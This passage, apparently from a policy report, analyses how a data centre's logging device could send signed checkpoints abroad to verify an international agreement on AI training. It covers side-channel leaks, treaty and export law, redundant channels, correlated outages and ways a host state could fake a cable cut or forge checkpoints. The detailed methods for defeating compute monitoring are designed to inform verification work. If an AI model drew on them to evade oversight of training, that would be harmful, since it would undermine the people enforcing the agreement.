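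A law that forbids secrecy does not guarantee disclosure either. The same state secrets law bars officials from classifying information on the state of the environment, and it was in force in August 2019, when five Russian radiation stations stopped sending data to Vienna.

### Why log size and timing reveal more than the hash

If every log entry includes a secret random number, an analyst abroad can't learn anything about the entries from the root hash. But the analyst can subtract the log size in one checkpoint from the size in the next to see how much the data centre recorded in between.

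Suppose the device writes an entry whenever a computing job starts. If the log has 1,204,310 entries at 9 o'clock and 1,204,730 at 10, the data centre started 420 jobs in that hour. A year of these counts would show the staff's working hours, the holidays and every major breakdown. If the number fell from hundreds an hour to two or three and stayed there for weeks, an analyst might guess that one large training run was using the chips.

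The amount of data is small. If the hourly count is always below 1,024, each count fits in 10 bits, and a year of them takes about 11 kilobytes. The root hashes for the same year take 280 kilobytes but reveal nothing about the work. Timestamps can be as informative as the sizes if the device signs a checkpoint at the end of each job, because the intervals then show how long the jobs took.

It is better to give the monitoring side only the information the agreement promises and remove the rest. The monitoring side might welcome the extra information, since it is looking for large training runs, but a host that discovered an unagreed disclosure would have a good reason to invoke its secrecy law.

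Writing log entries at a fixed rate removes most of the information a checkpoint would otherwise reveal. If the device writes exactly one entry a minute, the log grows by 60 entries an hour whether the chips are busy or idle. Anyone can calculate the log size from the time, so sending the size reveals nothing new. A timestamp exactly on the hour is equally predictable.

The entries then need enough room for busy minutes. One option is to make each entry 4,096 bytes, enough for 16 job records of 256 bytes each, and pad any unused space. The log would take about 2.2 gigabytes a year, which is trivial for a data centre. But if more than 16 jobs started in a minute, the log would have to record some of them in later entries. A host could start 100,000 tiny jobs and delay the record of an incriminating one by more than four days.

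It would be safer to keep each minute's jobs in a separate list and write only the list's hash into the log. The entry then has the same length for 3 jobs as for 100,000, and no job has to wait. The host should still pad the lists and encrypt any second copy stored in another country, since the file sizes would otherwise show how busy each minute was.

The proofs can also leak the volume of traffic. When the packet-hashing gateway puts 720 billion hashes into one hourly tree, an inclusion proof contains up to 40 hashes. In an hour with 90 billion, it would contain at most 37. Anyone who saw the proofs could therefore estimate the traffic to within about a factor of two. Padding every tree to the same depth would hide the difference, as long as the filler looked like real hashes.

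A log's name can reveal a location or project, so it should be a neutral number. Padding can't hide outages, which show up as missing checkpoints.

These precautions would also strengthen the legal case. A Chinese or Russian official could plausibly argue that a changing log size revealed industrial activity, but that argument would be much harder to make about a number anyone could work out from a clock.

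### Why a treaty alone does not send the data

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States has not ratified the Convention, but the rule also binds states as customary law. A host that had promised hourly checkpoints in a treaty could not use its data laws to excuse their absence, including laws it passed later.

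The International Court of Justice applied the rule in 2012, in Belgium's case against Senegal over the former Chadian president Hissène Habré. Senegal had failed to prosecute him for torture, partly because it had not passed the necessary legislation. The Court held that neither the missing legislation nor the decisions of Senegal's own courts excused the breach.

The rule applies only to binding treaties, and a political declaration or an understanding between regulators may not be one. A treaty can also contain its own exceptions. If it promised checkpoints "in accordance with national law", or let a party withhold anything it considered vital to its security, a host could block them without breaching the treaty. The American version of the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections has such an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance.

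Inspectors do not get the data just because withholding it clearly breaches a treaty. Iran remained bound by its safeguards agreement after its 2025 law suspended cooperation with the IAEA, but inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites. Engineers at a data centre also have to obey the law as their own courts and police apply it, so they cannot rely on a treaty provision that those courts would not enforce.

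Countries differ in how they apply treaties in domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations bind the country internationally but are not enforceable in its courts until Congress legislates. Russia's constitution ranks treaties above ordinary statutes, but not above the constitution. The EU's Court of Justice found in 2017 that a planned agreement to send air passenger data to Canada was incompatible with fundamental rights, so the EU could not conclude it in that form.

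Each party should therefore put an export permission into its own law before the first logging device starts working. The permission, and the matching article in the agreement, should:

- describe the checkpoint format exactly and declare that a checkpoint in that format is not secret, important or otherwise restricted data;
- cover the whole series of checkpoints, so that officials cannot restrict it later by arguing that the parts reveal more in combination;
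- name every permitted recipient and route, including foreign government agencies, embassies, inspectors and satellite operators;
- protect the operator, its staff and its carriers from penalties for sending a checkpoint;
- stay in force unless the other parties agree to change it, whatever lists or regulations the host adopts later.

With such a permission, a company would no longer have to guess what the law allows, as the Chinese AIS operators did. A government could stop the checkpoints only by repealing the permission or openly ignoring it, and the other parties would know that the government was responsible.

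The log entries need separate terms, because export laws may apply to them even if they stay in the country. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if it happens on US soil. China's rules treat data on a server in China as exported when someone abroad can consult it. If the monitoring side challenges an entry, the secure facility that examines it should therefore be in the host state and release only the result. The permission would have to cover that result, the foreign equipment in the facility and anyone who needs to see the entry to settle a dispute.

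## Comparing the channels for one data centre

Measurements from Russia and Iran stopped reaching international monitors without anyone forging a signature. Authentication protected any data that arrived, but none could arrive without the host state's consent.

Foreigners managed without that consent only when they could collect the data from somewhere the host did not control. The US embassy measured Beijing's air from its own grounds, and satellites could still pick up ships that China's coastal receivers no longer reported. A logging device has to stay in the data centre, so its position is closer to that of a test-ban station. The cases also differ in ways that affect how far they apply to it:

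| Case | Size of the data | Who ran the equipment | Value of late data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban stations in Russia | 2 to 150 kilobits per second | Host state | High, since analysts can still look for isotopes |
| Cameras in Iran | Gigabytes per camera in three months | IAEA, but Iran kept the recordings | High, but the Agency never got them |
| US air monitor in Beijing | One number an hour | US embassy | Good for research, useless for deciding whether to go outside |
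| Ship positions in China | Over 15 million signals a day | Private companies | Low, because the ships have moved |
| Audit papers in China | The files of eight audits | Private accounting firms | High, because audits concern past years |
| Checkpoints from the data centre | 208 bytes an hour | Monitoring side built the device, host controls the building | Fixes the record, but may come too late to stop a training run |

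The checkpoint's main advantage is its small size. Baker and colleagues estimate that the full output of one network tap inside a computing cluster would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. No embassy or inspector could carry out that much data, but an inspector can read a checkpoint aloud over the telephone.

### Four ways out

Suppose the data centre is 1,000 kilometres from the capital, the device uses Ed25519 signatures, and inspectors visit once a month.

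| | Ordinary internet | Satellite | Embassy | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Under a second | Under a second by broadband, 160 seconds at the slow rate that resists jamming | Under a second by leased line, up to 10½ days by courier and bag | Up to 30 days, plus the journey |
| Capacity | Gigabytes an hour | 4.5 gigabytes an hour by broadband, 4.5 kilobytes at the slow rate | 29 megabytes an hour by line, 25 gigabytes per disc | 25 gigabytes per disc, 32 bytes from memory |
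| Who can block it | Host state and its carriers | Host state, satellite operator and the operator's government | Host state and the embassy's own government | Host state |
| Is blocking visible? | The silence is, but its cause is not | The same, though a record of noise at the antenna can later reveal jamming | A cut line looks like a fault, but a courier can report that guards turned her back | Yes, because a refused visit has a date |
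| Legal basis | The AI agreement and an export permission | A radio licence written into the agreement | The agreement as far as the embassy, then Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations | The agreement's rules on inspections and visas |
| Can cosignatures return? | Yes, unless the host drops the replies | Yes, but incoming signals are easier to jam | Yes, by line or in the bag | Yes, on paper at the next visit |

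Only the inspector reads the device directly, which matters if the host has a copy of the signing key.

### The chance that three links fail together

The test-ban organization wants each of its links to work more than 99.5% of the time. Suppose the data centre's internet, satellite and embassy links are each down for 0.5% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are down in a given hour is

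0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125

or 1 in 8 million. With 8,760 hours in a year, an accident would silence all three for an hour about once every 900 years.

A shared fault changes this estimate greatly, as it did for the five Russian stations. If a single fault took down all three links for eight hours once every ten years, the chance that all three are down in a given hour would rise to about 1 in 11,000, more than 700 times as high.

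Shared faults are common. Governments ordered 19 of the 49 internet disruptions that the network company Cloudflare recorded between July and September 2026, and power failures caused another 14 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3*). In Honduras, a power failure at one interconnection facility affected at least 11 major providers and cut the country's web traffic by 63% for about three hours. A data centre that had bought connections from several of those providers could have lost them all at once.

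A government order can have the same effect. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that in Iran's January shutdown, the number of visible computers fell by 98.7% at the state telecom company, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. Those operators ran separate networks but reached the outside world through the same state gateway. Afghanistan's blackout in autumn 2025 also disrupted telephone service. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, explained in a DW report that Afghan calls run largely over the fibre network, so cutting the fibre would stop them too. An inspector there could not have used the ordinary telephone network to report a checkpoint home.

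Outsiders can easily overestimate how separate the routes are. When Syria lost its internet on 29 November 2012, the government blamed terrorists for cutting a cable. Prince (2012), in *How Syria Turned Off the Internet*, thought this unlikely because all four cables connecting the country to the outside world would have had to fail at once. Routes had also disappeared in an orderly way over two minutes, which suggested that somebody had changed the router settings.

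*Keeping Syria connected during war* (Madory, 2025) reports a different explanation from an engineer at Syria Telecom, who said that a link had lost power on the single 400-kilometre route to the coast on which all the country's traffic depended by November 2012. He also said that all its international circuits ended in one building in Damascus. He is one pseudonymous source, and Edward Snowden had relayed another story, in which American hackers broke a router by mistake. Whichever story is true, the engineer's description of the network undermines the argument about four cables. Cloudflare used the same argument about a Syrian outage in 2013, when, by the engineer's account, the circuits still ended in that building.

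The monitoring side should therefore get a map of the physical routes and test the map before the device starts working. The host could switch off each route in turn for an hour while the monitoring side checked that the others still worked.

The routes should differ in three respects:

- **Operator.** Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours in July 2025 because of a software fault, so a second Starlink terminal would have been no help.
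- **Medium.** A digger can cut two cables in the same trench, but not a radio link.
- **Legal basis.** An emergency order to telecom carriers could stop the internet connection and the leased line together. It would not revoke a satellite licence written into the agreement, or give the police a right to stop an embassy's courier.

All the equipment at the site still shares the building's power supply. If the device, the satellite terminal and the modems draw 100 watts in total, running them for three days takes 7.2 kilowatt-hours, which a household battery can store.

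### A combined arrangement

The data centre could use the four channels together as follows:

1. The device signs a checkpoint on the hour. The host's warden has ten minutes to review it.
2. The device sends identical copies by internet, by satellite and by leased line to the embassies of two rival parties.
3. The monitoring side forwards the checkpoint to the witnesses abroad and returns their cosignatures by every route that is open.
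4. If no copy has arrived for two hours, the host has to explain why in writing.
5. After six hours of silence, an accredited inspector stationed at one of the embassies sets out for the site. She reads the newest checkpoint from the device's screen and takes a signed copy back to the embassy, which can send it home by diplomatic bag.
6. Inspectors visit every month even if nothing has gone wrong. The monitoring side treats any refused visit like a missing checkpoint.

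The two-hour and six-hour limits are judgment calls. With shorter limits, people would make unnecessary trips, because ordinary faults often last a few hours.

The device should use every route every hour instead of keeping some in reserve. The extra copies add only a few hundred bytes, and an unused route may be broken when it is needed. Hourly use also gives the monitoring side a record of which routes usually fail together.

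If the leased line has to share a trench with the internet cable, the embassy link could instead run over high-frequency radio, which the INF Treaty let resident inspectors use.

### How long a false log could last

The next table assumes that the sealed device keeps the true log while the host tries to show a different one abroad.

| Channels in use | False log if the host has a copy of the key | False log if the key is safe | Time to notice that checkpoints have stopped |
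|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | No limit | Impossible | 1 to 2 hours |
| Satellite only | No limit | Impossible | 1 to 2 hours |
| Embassy link only | No limit | Impossible | 1 to 2 hours |
| Monthly inspector only | 30 days | Impossible | 30 days |
| All four | 30 days | Impossible | 1 to 2 hours |

A host with the key could connect its own computer to the satellite terminal or the embassy line and send false but properly signed checkpoints. The law protects a message inside the embassy but doesn't ensure that it is true. Only an inspector's reading of the device would end the deception, so daily readings would cut its maximum length from 30 days to one.

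Adding the three links to monthly visits makes the deception riskier, although the limit stays at 30 days. The host would have to intercept the true checkpoint on every route for 720 hours in a row. If one got out, it would contradict the false checkpoint for the same hour, and both would have valid signatures. If the host has a 1% chance of missing one in any hour, its chance of getting through the month without missing one is 0.99^720, or about 1 in 1,400. It could avoid this risk by disconnecting the device completely, but it would have to break the cable seals, which the inspector would notice.

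None of these limits applies if the host can also rewrite the log inside the device, or feed it false readings.

### A cable cut and a faked one

Suppose the internet connection and the leased line share a trench because the installers found only one cable route out of town. In one scenario, a digger cuts the cable at 12:20. In the other, the host carries out a partition attack by blocking both lines and jamming the satellite terminal, then claims that a digger cut the cable.

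| Time | Real cable cut | Partition presented as a cable cut |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | The noon checkpoint arrives by every route | The same |
| 13:10 | Only the satellite copy arrives | Nothing arrives |
| 14:10 | The satellite copy arrives. The host reports a cable cut, and other customers on that cable are offline | Nothing arrives. The host reports a cable cut |
| 15:10 | The satellite copy arrives, with a test result that locates the break | Nothing arrives. The host sends a photograph of a broken cable |
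| 16:10 and 17:10 | Satellite copies arrive and cosignatures return | Nothing arrives |
| 18:10 | The same | Nothing arrives. The inspector leaves the embassy |
| 19:10 and 20:10 | The same | Nothing arrives |
| 21:10 | Engineers have repaired the cable, and every route works | Every route works again, and a 9 p.m. checkpoint arrives |
| Next morning | No hour is in doubt | The inspector reads the device |

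In the real accident, the monitoring side can see the log throughout. At 13:10 it knows that two links in the same trench have failed and that the device is still running, so it can wait for the repair.

At 13:10 in the partition, the only available evidence is that three links have failed within an hour. A cable cut explains two of them. If satellite faults were independent of the cable cut, the chance that the terminal was also down in that hour would be 1 in 200. The site may have lost power, but the battery should have kept the terminal running. A fault in the logging device is also possible and would stop all the copies.

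By 14:10, measurements of other networks can help check the host's story. *Down for Failure* (2019) recognises power cuts by the fact that they affect all the internet providers in a region about equally, while other faults usually affect only some of them. For example, a cable cut in Saint Lucia in June 2026 kept one provider's traffic near zero for about 20 hours, but the country's total traffic fell by only about 60% (Ohlsen, 2026, *Natural disasters and government interference*). If other customers on the supposedly broken cable are still online, the host's story is false.

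A careful host would disconnect the neighbours as well, and traffic data might then not show whether the outage was deliberate. Ohlsen found that a power failure in Tanzania in June 2026 left nearly the same trace as the blackout the government had ordered the previous October. A cable fault may only slow a country's connections, as happened in Pakistan according to Combs (2026), in *Pakistan internet problems related to subsea cable faults, telecoms authority says*. A slow connection could still carry a 208-byte checkpoint, so it would not excuse a missing one.

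The timing of an outage is weaker evidence. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) compared government-ordered national shutdowns with accidental outages between 2018 and 2021. The median shutdown lasted 5.5 hours, and the median accidental outage lasted two hours. About 87% of shutdowns started on the hour or half hour, compared with 40% of accidental outages, and at least 55% of shutdowns lasted a multiple of 30 minutes, compared with 15% of accidental outages. All three of the project's measurements (route announcements, replies to test messages and stray traffic) picked up 94.5% of shutdowns, compared with 55.3% of accidental outages.

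If these signs were independent, all three would appear together about 14 times as often in shutdowns as in accidental outages (2.2 × 3.7 × 1.7). The data contained about four outages for every shutdown, so the odds would be about 3.5 to 1 that an event with all three signs had been ordered. But Myanmar, Syria and Iraq accounted for 143 of the 182 shutdowns, and their nightly or exam-time cuts produced much of the pattern. The events were also national, whereas the host might block only one building. A host that had read the study could also avoid matching the pattern by starting at a time like 12:20, when this one did.

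The host's explanation needs checking too. According to a correction in the San Mateo Daily Journal (2025), the Associated Press reported during the Afghan blackout that the Taliban had blamed old cables, then withdrew the story because the Taliban had made no such statement. The United Nations' *Out of reach* (2026) records that the Taliban's spokesman denied the repair explanation, while another official told the media that service was back by order of the prime minister. A written explanation from a named official, giving the time and place of the break, would at least commit the host to claims others can test.

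Engineers can locate a break in a fibre by sending a pulse of light down it and timing the reflection. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres per second in glass, so a break 40 kilometres away returns an echo after 400 microseconds. The equipment at the site could run this test and send the result by satellite. The result would show whether the cable was broken or blocked, but not whether a break was an accident or sabotage. A host could damage its own cable as easily as somebody damaged two trunk cables in Russia's Far East in September 2026. *В "Ростелекоме" прокомментировали повреждения каналов связи на Дальнем Востоке* (Ананьева, 2026) reports that one was dug up and severed, and a pole carrying the other was sawn through. The operator, Rostelecom, said it restored service within an hour.

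The satellite link is therefore the better test. To keep the device silent, the host has to block the radio signal as well, and a broken cable cannot explain that. If the signing key is safe, the 21:00 checkpoint, sent once the links are back, covers everything the device wrote during the blackout, including the noise it recorded at its antenna from 13:00 onwards. The monitoring side can ask to see those entries, and the host cannot replace them with entries that show no noise.

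If the host has a copy of the key, it can send a false 9 p.m. checkpoint for a log in which the chips were idle and the antenna recorded no jamming. The consistency proof from noon would still work, because the host changed only later entries. Only the inspector's comparison at the device would expose the false checkpoint. If the host turned her away at the gate, it would need an excuse other than a broken cable, since that would not stop her from reading the device's screen.
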